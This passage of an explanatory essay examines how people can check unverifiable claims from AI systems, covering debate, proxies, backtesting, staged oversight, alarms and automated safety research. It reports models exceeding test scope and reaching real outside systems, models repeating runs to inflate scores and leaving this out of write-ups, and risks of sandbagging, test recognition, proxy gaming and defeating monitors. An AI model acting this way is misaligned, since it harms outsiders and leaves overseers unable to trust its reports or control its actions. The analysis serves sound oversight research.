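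Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate protocol for arguments that may hide a flaw neither side can find. One debater splits the claim into steps, and the other only assigns each step a probability of being true. The first debater then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If the argument does hide such a flaw, the second debater can give its steps low probabilities, and the first cannot show that any of those probabilities is wrong. The researchers prove that an honest debater wins on average against a dishonest one without needing much more computing power.

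However, the protocol also rejects some correct arguments whose conclusions change when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. Its *f* is low, but these rejections sometimes make its *s* low too. Forecasts over decades may often be this sensitive, because small differences in growth or birth rates compound.

Some knowledge has no step-by-step argument behind it. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably 90% sure of something far more often than they can write an argument a layperson could check, because their confidence comes partly from having seen many similar cases. A predictive model's knowledge may well be like this. Splitting the pension forecast also eventually produces steps such as "birth rates will stay low in the 2040s", which nobody can check today either.

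### Measuring something that happens sooner

If the outcome is decades away, people can measure something earlier that predicts it. Economists have a method for combining several early measurements, which Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). It needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that has recorded early outcomes, *S*, for people who did and did not receive a treatment. The other is a set of older records that contain both the early outcomes and the late one, *Y*. Researchers use the older records to predict the late outcome from the early ones:

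index = E[*Y* | *S*]

The index is the average late outcome among people with the same early outcomes. The researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment, then estimate the long-term effect by subtracting the untreated people's average index from the treated people's.

Suppose older records show that people who work throughout the first 18 months after losing a job are in work for 70% of the next nine years, while people who do not work at all in those months are in work for 20%. If a training programme moves 10 of every 100 participants from the second group to the first, its estimated long-term effect is 10% of the 50-point difference, or 5 percentage points.

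The key assumption is that, among people with the same early outcomes, the treatment makes no further difference to the late one. In the example, the training must help people only by getting them into work early. If it also teaches a skill that starts to help after five years, the index will miss that benefit. The link between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the experiment as in the older records.

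Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that had already run for nine years. They could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years using employment rates from the first year and a half. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, would have been 35% smaller than with the nine-year data.

The assumption failed in a notorious medical case. After a heart attack, patients whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of them, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients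 on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs reduced them. But the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the count of extra beats did not capture, and those effects killed people. A proxy can therefore be accurate for years and then fail when people start acting on it.

This matters more if an AI system chooses the action. Suppose a planner searches thousands of pension reforms for the one that most increases savings in the first five years. It may well find one that leads workers to put money into their pensions and borrow the same amount elsewhere, which would raise measured savings without making anyone better off in old age. Similarly, the search in the vault can improve the camera footage without making the vault more secure.

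Researchers can test a proxy on earlier treatments whose early and late results are both known. Job training has some of these, but thirty-year pension reforms have very few.

### Scoring forecasts of the past

Tetlock waited 25 years to score forecasts made in 1997. In backtesting, researchers hide from a model everything that has happened since 1996, ask it to forecast something as though it were still that year, and score the answer at once. They can ask thousands of such questions, so they could estimate an error rate even for forecasts thirty years ahead.

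Hiding the outcomes of past events from a language model is difficult, because it learns from text that describes them and may remember the answer. Researchers call this leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model has to reason about the question if its training data end before that date, but it may recall the outcome if they run later.

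Leakage makes a model's measured error lower than its real error. Suppose a model's forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.20 when it does not know the outcome. If it remembers the outcomes of 30% of the questions in a backtest and gets those exactly right, its measured score will be 0.14. But it would do no better than 0.20 on questions about the future, which are the ones its users care about.

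The simplest remedy for leakage, instructing the model to ignore anything after a certain date, fails because language models cannot reliably tell which parts of their knowledge come from before that date, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). The paper instead proposes splitting the reasons for a forecast into separate claims, dating each one and allowing only verified claims into the final forecast. *TEMPO* (2026) describes training a model to use only information from before the date in question. This reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% across stock ranking, salary estimation and legal outcome prediction.

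Both methods control what the model uses in its answer, but the knowledge is still inside the model. That is a serious problem for readouts, which work on the model's internal state. A probe trained to detect "this country will enter a recession" could read the remembered outcome from the activations, even if the model has learned to leave it out of its reasoning. To backtest a readout properly, researchers would need a model whose training data end before the events. For a thirty-year forecast, that means a model trained on nothing written after 1996. There was far less digital text then, so such a model would probably be weaker than the one people want to use.

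The questions can also leak information about what happened later. Someone who writes a question in 2026 about what a person could have forecast in 1996 is likely to choose subjects that turned out to matter. A question about a small company's prospects therefore suggests that the company became important.

Even a clean backtest covers only one history. The thirty years to 2026 contained one pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and one financial crisis like that of 2008, and each affected thousands of outcomes at once. Ten thousand questions about the period are therefore far less informative than ten thousand independent ones. A backtest can test forecasts of what happened, but it can test forecasts of a policy's effect only if researchers have past experiments with known long-term results.

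### Relaxing the checks in stages

When people can check each case but would like to stop doing so, they can start by checking everything and then check less as the record grows. In the autumn of 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a pilot of this kind in Utah. Its AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

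1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage that covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample of prescriptions each week.

The system chooses only from pre-approved creams and other skin treatments, and does not treat severe acne. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for the company for twelve months and specifies that the state does not endorse the technology.

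In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to handle prescription renewal requests. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the company can move to random monthly samples. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would have about a 3% chance of passing the first test, so the standard is fairly strict.

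A good record supports claims about similar cases. If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about 3%. After 600 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.5%. These limits apply to later patients only if their cases resemble the earlier ones, and that might change. The company might update its software or expand into a state where more patients have dark skin, on which acne looks different. Patients might also learn which answers lead to a stronger cream.

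The early stages can miss rare errors. If the system misdiagnosed a skin cancer as acne in one patient in 10,000, there would be only a 6% chance of such a case among the first 600 patients. The weekly sample would probably miss it too. For mild acne this risk may be acceptable, because most mistakes are small and a patient whose skin does not improve can see a doctor.

The vault's owner could start the same way, by checking simple plans and gradually checking fewer. But the owner wants to stop checking when the plans become too complicated to understand, and such plans are a new kind of case. The human simulator would pass every stage because it answers as the people doing the checking would, so its passes would make the owner more confident without making the diamond safer.

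*Can we safely automate alignment research?* discusses the same step from tasks that people can judge well to tasks that they cannot. Carlsmith thinks that behavioural experiments could be very informative about whether good conduct carries over, provided that the AI systems are not deliberately distorting the evidence. A system that is distorting it, and can tell which cases people will check, has a reason to behave well only in those. Choosing the sample at random after the system has acted prevents it from knowing in advance which cases will be sampled, but doesn't help when it can recognise a case that no person could judge.

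### Teaching people until they can check

Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to extend human understanding. The assistants would do experiments, work out explanations and teach people what they had learned. The vault's owner might then recognise forms of tampering that were previously undetectable, and label them correctly when training a reporter. To give the idea its best chance, Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest.

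They object that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in training, may learn some things more easily than science can explain them. For example, a more powerful version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might be much easier to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The best way to understand biology might then be to train large networks that predict well, and people might know nothing about these networks except that they predict well.

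The vault's planner could likewise learn a physical effect in transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. If the assistants had not discovered that effect with the computing power available, neither they nor the owner would notice the tampering. A reporter that simulated the best available human understanding would then pass every test but miss the tampering in this plan.

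The objection depends on how much computing power people are willing to use. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computing power than training the predictor alone, because they expect developers to skip it otherwise. With more of it, assistants could explain more before anyone had to act.

Recent advances in AI-assisted research show how much people can check without an explanation. The maintainers of Lean certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day without understanding the argument, and biologists can measure a protein's shape without knowing why it folds that way. Because people can test such claims without understanding why they are true, the objection does not apply to them. It applies to claims that people test mainly by understanding them, such as the claim that a complicated plan is safe.

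The advances are less reassuring for those claims. With the Riemann hypothesis, the discovery came before the explanation. Better AI improves the predictors as well as the assistants. People will catch up only if the effort needed to explain falls faster than the effort needed to predict, and faster proofs are not evidence that this is happening.

Some explanations have taken little effort. Goodfire traced most of an Alzheimer's classifier's performance to the length of DNA fragments, which a laboratory can measure directly. The chess researchers taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's ideas, but only after discarding the great majority of the candidates. These successes don't show what share of a network's knowledge can be explained with little effort.

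Explaining a finished model might still be much easier than discovering its contents from scratch. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens giving us the code that runs our universe. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules, but with the code, people might need only a few years to see which parts correspond to familiar objects. Christiano and colleagues do not accept this as a solution because they want a procedure that finds the right correspondence in any model, and the best model might contain nothing that obviously matches "diamond".

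Human ability also limits how much teaching can help. Carlsmith doubts that AI help could enable average online crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory. He is more hopeful about using AI systems for large amounts of research that experiments can check, including research on how well methods such as debate work.

### What each method improves

The table applies the six properties of a checkable claim to the five methods.

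| Method | Properties it improves | Where it remains weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | Cost and delay, because the judge checks one disputed step; faking, because a rival looks for faults | Independence, if both debaters are copies of one model |
| **Short-term proxies** | Cost and delay; harm, because people can stop a bad policy early | Faking, because a planner can improve the proxy without improving the outcome |
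| **Backtesting** | Cost and delay; harm, because nobody acts on the forecasts; recurrence, because it supplies many settled cases | Independence, if the model remembers the outcomes |
| **Relaxing checks in stages** | Cost and delay; harm, because few patients face an untried system | Whether a test exists, because the early stages need one |
| **Teaching people** | Whether a test exists, because people can think of new ones; faking, because they can recognise more tricks | Independence, because people learn from the AI systems whose claims they are checking |

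People can combine these methods. For a pension reform, they could split the forecast into steps, use early savings as a proxy for one step, and backtest that proxy on reforms from the 1980s and 1990s. Fewer methods work for a plan that nobody understands, because it has no past cases with known outcomes and no early stage that resembles the later ones. The main ones left are debate and teaching, and both depend on AI systems that may share the planner's blind spots.

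## Which uses tolerate an unreliable readout, and which do not?

A weak readout can still be safe to use on claims that no method can check, because the risk depends on what people do with its output. Suppose a probe indicates whether a plan for the SmartVault would lose the diamond, and nobody can confirm the result. An owner who uses the probe to choose which plans to review again risks much less than one who carries out every plan it marks as safe.

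People sometimes need a trustworthy source even for claims they can test, because the test may be dangerous, the source may influence which claims they test, or the source may have left out what matters most.

### The same detector as an alarm and as sole approval

Imagine an electricity company whose AI system proposes 1,000 plans a year for rerouting power. Ten of them would cause a serious blackout. Engineers review every plan, catch nine of the ten harmful ones and approve all 990 safe ones. The company then buys a detector that flags 80% of harmful plans and 10% of safe ones.

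If the company uses the detector as an alarm, the engineers keep reviewing every plan, and they thoroughly investigate any approved plan that the detector flags. If these investigations always reach the right answer, the one harmful plan that gets past the engineers each year has an 80% chance of being caught. The company then carries out a harmful plan every five years on average, instead of every year.

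If the company relies on the detector alone for approval, it stops the reviews and carries out every plan the detector does not flag. The detector misses two of the ten harmful plans, so the company carries out twice as many harmful plans as it did before it had a detector.

| Harmful plans carried out per year | Detector works as measured | Detector misses every harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers only** | 1 | 1 |
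| **Engineers, with the detector as an alarm** | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Detector as sole approval** | 2 | 10 |

The right-hand column matters because detectors often do worse on new kinds of case. The lie-detecting probe, for example, did little better than guessing on models that had learned to lie in training. If a detector used only as an extra alarm fails completely, the company has the same protection it had before adding it, but if the detector's approval is all a plan needs, every harmful plan goes ahead.

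An alarm also has drawbacks. The detector flags 99 of the safe plans that the engineers approved, so the company pays for about 125 investigations for each harmful plan the alarm prevents. The engineers may also come to rely on the alarm and read less carefully. If their own catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, five harmful plans a year would get past them and the detector would miss one of those, which would wipe out the benefit. The calculation also assumes that the detector and the engineers miss different plans. If they miss the same ones, the alarm adds nothing.

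The company could unintentionally start using the alarm to approve proposals. Suppose that, on a difficult problem, 90% of the system's proposals are harmful in ways the engineers cannot see. Whenever the detector flags one, the engineers don't investigate and instead ask for another until one passes. The proposal that passes has a two in three chance of being harmful.

For the vault, investigating a flagged plan may not settle whether it is harmful. The alarm can still be useful if the owner has an acceptable alternative, such as a simpler plan that people understand.

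In 2026, Anthropic used a two-stage alarm to scan about 481 million of its own transcripts, as described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, because their instructions described a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had left the models online. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

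Finding all four known incidents is a real but small test of the scan, since a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts but found only three of the incidents, because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models were also online. No one could have detected this gap from the search's result alone. This is the main weakness of an alarm, so the absence of an alert should not replace other checks.

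### Several weak sources, and steps that people can undo

A weak readout can also help support a conclusion when there is other evidence for it. One favourable verdict from the "Did you lie?" probe raises an auditor's confidence that a model is honest only from 50% to 65%. Four favourable verdicts from equally weak sources would raise it to 92% if their errors were independent, but it would stay at 65% if all four made the same mistakes.

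Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of its own models uses this kind of reasoning. It argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected harmful tendencies that affect all their behaviour. Four lines of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers tried to train bad models, the training these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion requires them to be at least partly independent.

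The report also notes that this is open to doubt, because models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could distort both the assessment of its behaviour and the experience with its predecessors. A readout of the model's activations would be of some help, even with a high error rate, if it depended less than they do on the model's behaviour.

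A weak readout is also tolerable when its user can act in small, reversible steps, because less is lost if the claim is false. Suppose a city learns from a traffic model that closing a street to cars would reduce accidents over the next twenty years, which nobody can test beforehand, and that acting on this claim is worth £200,000 if it is true. Blocking the street with planters loses £20,000 if the claim is false, because the city can take them away again. By the break-even formula for an unchecked claim, the readout then has to be right at least 9% of the time. Rebuilding the street as a park on the same claim loses £2 million if it is false, so the readout has to be right at least 91% of the time.

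The cheaper option depends on the city noticing that the closure was a mistake. If accidents rose slowly on nearby streets and nobody connected them with the planters, the loss could grow far beyond £20,000. Anthropic's risk report assesses reversible threats separately from irreversible ones, and assesses "diffuse sandbagging" separately from other reversible threats. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. If a model did slightly poor work on thousands of tasks, people could correct it once they knew, but perhaps no single event would ever make them look.

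A series of reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. A city that hands one more junction to an automatic controller each month could easily undo any single transfer, but after ten years it may have no staff left who can run the junctions.

### When a testable claim still needs a trusted source

Some tests are easy to run but dangerous. A tester can find out whether an AI model keeps within its instructions when it has internet access by connecting it and watching. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security puzzle in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did then, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the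 scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

The test produced a clear result, but outsiders bore part of the burden. The institute could not have known beforehand whether the test was safe to run without a reliable forecast of the model's behaviour, which the test was meant to provide. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. Tests without it are safer but less conclusive, because a model may behave differently when it cannot contact anyone.

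A source can also mislead people by what it leaves out. Suppose a medical model has learned mainly from men's records, and a laboratory tests every sign of heart disease that people read out of it. Each sign that passes is real, so the laboratory never believes a false claim. But signs that occur mainly in women never reach the laboratory, and after a few years doctors may conclude that there are none. The break-even formula omits this loss because it counts only the claims people receive. The laboratory can limit the loss by reserving some of its tests, perhaps a fifth, for ideas from other sources. If those ideas pass as often as the model's, the laboratory is relying too much on the model.

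The third problem is omission. If a readout lists nine side effects of a drug, doctors can test for each of them. But patients also need to know that the list is complete, and confirming the nine does not show that.

A second source lets doctors estimate how many side effects both sources have missed, with the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose another readout lists eight side effects, six of which are among the nine on the first list. It has found two thirds of the first list, so its eight are probably about two thirds of all the effects, which makes about twelve. The two lists contain eleven between them, so doctors should expect roughly one more. The true number is higher if both readouts tend to miss the same effects, as two readouts of the same model probably would. Neither of those could list an effect that the model had not learned.

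It helps to be told what a source has left out. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the report, to protect information that could help competitors, so readers cannot check METR's conclusions for themselves. But they at least know where the gaps are, because METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which probes and sparse autoencoders do not come with.

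### AI systems that do safety research

AI safety research involves almost every use described so far. AI systems already do some of this research, and people have to decide which of the results to rely on. The results mostly come from what the systems write, not from readouts of their internals, but people still have to judge when a claim needs a trustworthy source.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research according to how people evaluate it:

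- **Work scored by a number.** The evaluator asks whether a clear measure improved. Much research on making AI more capable is like this, for example work to make a model train faster.
- **Normal science.** The evaluator asks whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new predictions that someone can test, and whether the mathematics is correct. Carlsmith includes biology, physics and mathematics, and also much empirical research on safety.
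- **Conceptual research.** Neither experiments nor proofs help much, so people have to think about whether the argument is right. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future belong here, and so do some questions about how to control AI systems more capable than any that exist.

Carlsmith thinks that people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in conceptual fields, where they seldom agree. He is therefore optimistic about automating the safety research that people can check, and he argues that this would help with the research that is harder to check. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods for judging difficult work, such as debate, tests of whether good behaviour carries over to new tasks, and tools for looking inside models.

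Debate helps people judge a piece of research directly. When they cannot do that, they can judge whether the system that produced it did its honest best, and readouts matter mainly for this purpose. A probe that could reliably detect whether a system believes its own argument would be very valuable for conceptual research, but the best current probes are far from being able to do this.

The argument has a gap when it applies the tested methods to conceptual work. Suppose a thousand experiments show that a certain form of debate makes judges more accurate on questions with known answers. Whether it also does so on questions that no experiment can settle is itself a conceptual question. Researchers can narrow the gap by testing on questions that people once had to argue about and later settled, but somebody still has to judge how closely those resemble the open ones.

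One commenter on the essay argued that success in capabilities research can be measured by AI revenue or, later, by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, whereas safety research relies on human judgement that may be wrong. Capabilities researchers can also fail and try again. If so, capabilities research may be easier to automate, however much effort goes into safety research. Carlsmith largely agreed, and took this as a reason to slow capabilities work as well.

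Another reader objected that normal science depends heavily on conceptual thinking. The reader gave the example of measuring how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release to signal to each other. One kind of measurement gave about one millisecond and another about ten. Repeating both experiments would only reproduce both figures. Somebody has to realise that one experiment measured something else, probably how long the chemical takes to clear the gap between two cells.

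Carlsmith replied that the category depends on how people can evaluate a result, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but experiments and mathematics could test it. Similarly, once someone suggests that the two experiments measured different things, researchers can test that.

The reader replied that when people ask an AI system whether a paper lacks an important idea, they can usually check an idea it names, but they can't check an answer that nothing is missing. In the terms used above, the same system can be useful as an alarm and unsafe as an approval. Carlsmith thought that, as long as AI systems are not deliberately withholding ideas, the same difficulty affects every field, including capabilities research, where nobody knows which better designs a system failed to suggest. That is true, but a company that misses a better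 design loses some efficiency, while one that misses the flaw in a safety argument may act on the argument.

A system could also withhold ideas on purpose. Carlsmith warns that a system secretly pursuing its own aims might hold back good research even when people can tell good research from bad. Checking everything it hands over would not reveal this.

A third reader thought that the division into three types was a distraction, and that only how hard a claim is to verify mattered. This reader argued that scientists eventually abandon bad ideas because opponents can keep gathering evidence until nobody can dispute it, as happened in the debate over whether continents move, while bad ideas in philosophy can persist indefinitely. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what matters in the end, but defended the division as an account of what makes verification easy.

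### What it took to check AI research in 2026

Even work scored by a number needs inspection. The research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model in the later stages of its development. Researchers had recently found one, but neither model had seen their paper. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method did not improve performance.

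The models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a good score by chance. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both models also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that these did little or that they came from earlier work.

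Owen and Bye found that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a detector of false statements might have passed them. People discovered the problem by going through the runs and the models' reasoning. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not fully match it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that can't be scored with a single number. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model meets data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed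 the resulting papers as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but were much worse at choosing what to pursue. Each began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five.

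Bayes' rule shows why it is a mistake to treat a negative result from a small experiment as strong evidence against an idea. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and the experiment would detect the effect 20% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it is not. After a negative result, the chance is still 27%. If the experiment could detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance to 4%. The agents treated weak negative results as though they were strong ones, and so ended up with their weakest ideas. Someone who checked only the final papers would not have seen the ideas that the agents gave up.

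Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. The failure came from poor judgement, so even a perfect lie detector would not have caught it.

AI reviewers were better at criticizing the research than the agents were at doing it. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and its comments included many of the faults that human experts later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also never have recommended acceptance. In the formula, *f* was therefore low, but *s* is unknown.

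Conference peer review is also a poor check. When a leading machine-learning conference had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and each would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Still, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the failures on one of the questions. METR (2026) noticed something similar when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5. The model solved software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. These results fit Carlsmith's division. AI did far better that year in mathematics, where a computer can check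 every step of a proof.

They also fit with fast progress on capabilities. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. AI can speed up research a great deal through engineering and work scored by a number while people still choose the questions. This situation also worried Carlsmith's commenter, since capabilities research contains more work that is easy to check.

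Measuring those capabilities takes judgement as well. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it handled some of the results. According to R&D World, discarding those results gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider any of its figures robust.

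It is harder still to establish whether the models are safe. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that a model may score well on a company's safety tests only because training taught it to.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They thought the report's evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

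This conclusion relies on the models' limited abilities, which are easier to check than their aims. People can test a model's abilities by giving it difficult tasks, provided that it isn't hiding them, but they have no comparable test of its aims. Limited ability is less reassuring each time the models improve. In November, after reviewing what the same report said about automated research, METR again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Once limited ability no longer reassures people, they will need evidence about the models' aims, and a readout would have to be most reliable when used for that purpose.

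The October review was also a weak check in one respect, because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers could question the report's reasoning but could not look for evidence it omitted. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### A few large decisions

Hubinger thought microscope AI best suited to a few large decisions, such as those of a chief executive, but such decisions are hard to check because there are so few of them. Suppose a chief executive uses a readout to decide on five mergers or new factories a year. To be 95% confident that the readout is wrong less than once in a hundred decisions, the company would need to see about 300 decisions without a mistake, which would take 60 years. By then both the model and the market would have changed. Each decision also differs from the last,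 the results arrive late, and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. A trial run is seldom possible, because a company can learn little about a full merger by carrying out part of one.

People can still use microscope AI for such decisions, but they should use it in more limited ways. The chief executive could ask for a list of possible dangers found in the model's representation of the merger, such as a supplier that depends on the rival firm, and have staff investigate each one. If the list is often wrong, the company loses some staff time. The readout would need to be far more reliable for the company to treat an empty list as permission to go ahead. The company can also use readouts on the smaller, testable claims behind the decision, such as how many customers will leave if prices rise.

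The table gives the weakest guarantee that would justify each use, on the ladder of guarantees that runs from doing better than chance to honesty in the worst case. Conceptual research and plans found by search need a high level because the situation may favour the readout's mistakes.

| Use of the readout | Check available | Cost of an error | Guarantee needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposing theorems or proteins to test** | A proof checker or a laboratory measurement | A little computing or laboratory time | Better than chance |
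| **Trying a policy that a city can easily undo** | Watching the results and stopping | Small, if somebody notices in time | Better than chance |
| **Raising an alarm about plans that engineers also review** | A thorough investigation of each flagged plan | A wasted investigation, or a miss that the engineers would have made anyway | A known error rate on familiar cases |
| **Adding to other evidence in an audit of a model** | The other evidence, if its errors are independent | Too much confidence in the model | The same error rate on unfamiliar cases |
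| **Listing the side effects of a drug** | A trial for each listed effect; only a second, independent list for omissions | Injury from an effect that nobody looked for | The same error rate on unfamiliar cases |
| **Making a large business decision that nobody can reverse** | None for the decision as a whole, though people can test some of the claims behind it | The company's survival, in the worst case | The same error rate on unfamiliar cases |
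| **Accepting an AI system's conceptual safety research** | Debate and expert judgement | Misplaced trust in more powerful systems | Reliability under selection |
| **Giving sole approval to plans that a search has chosen and nobody understands** | None before acting, and perhaps none afterwards | Possibly catastrophic and permanent | Worst-case honesty |
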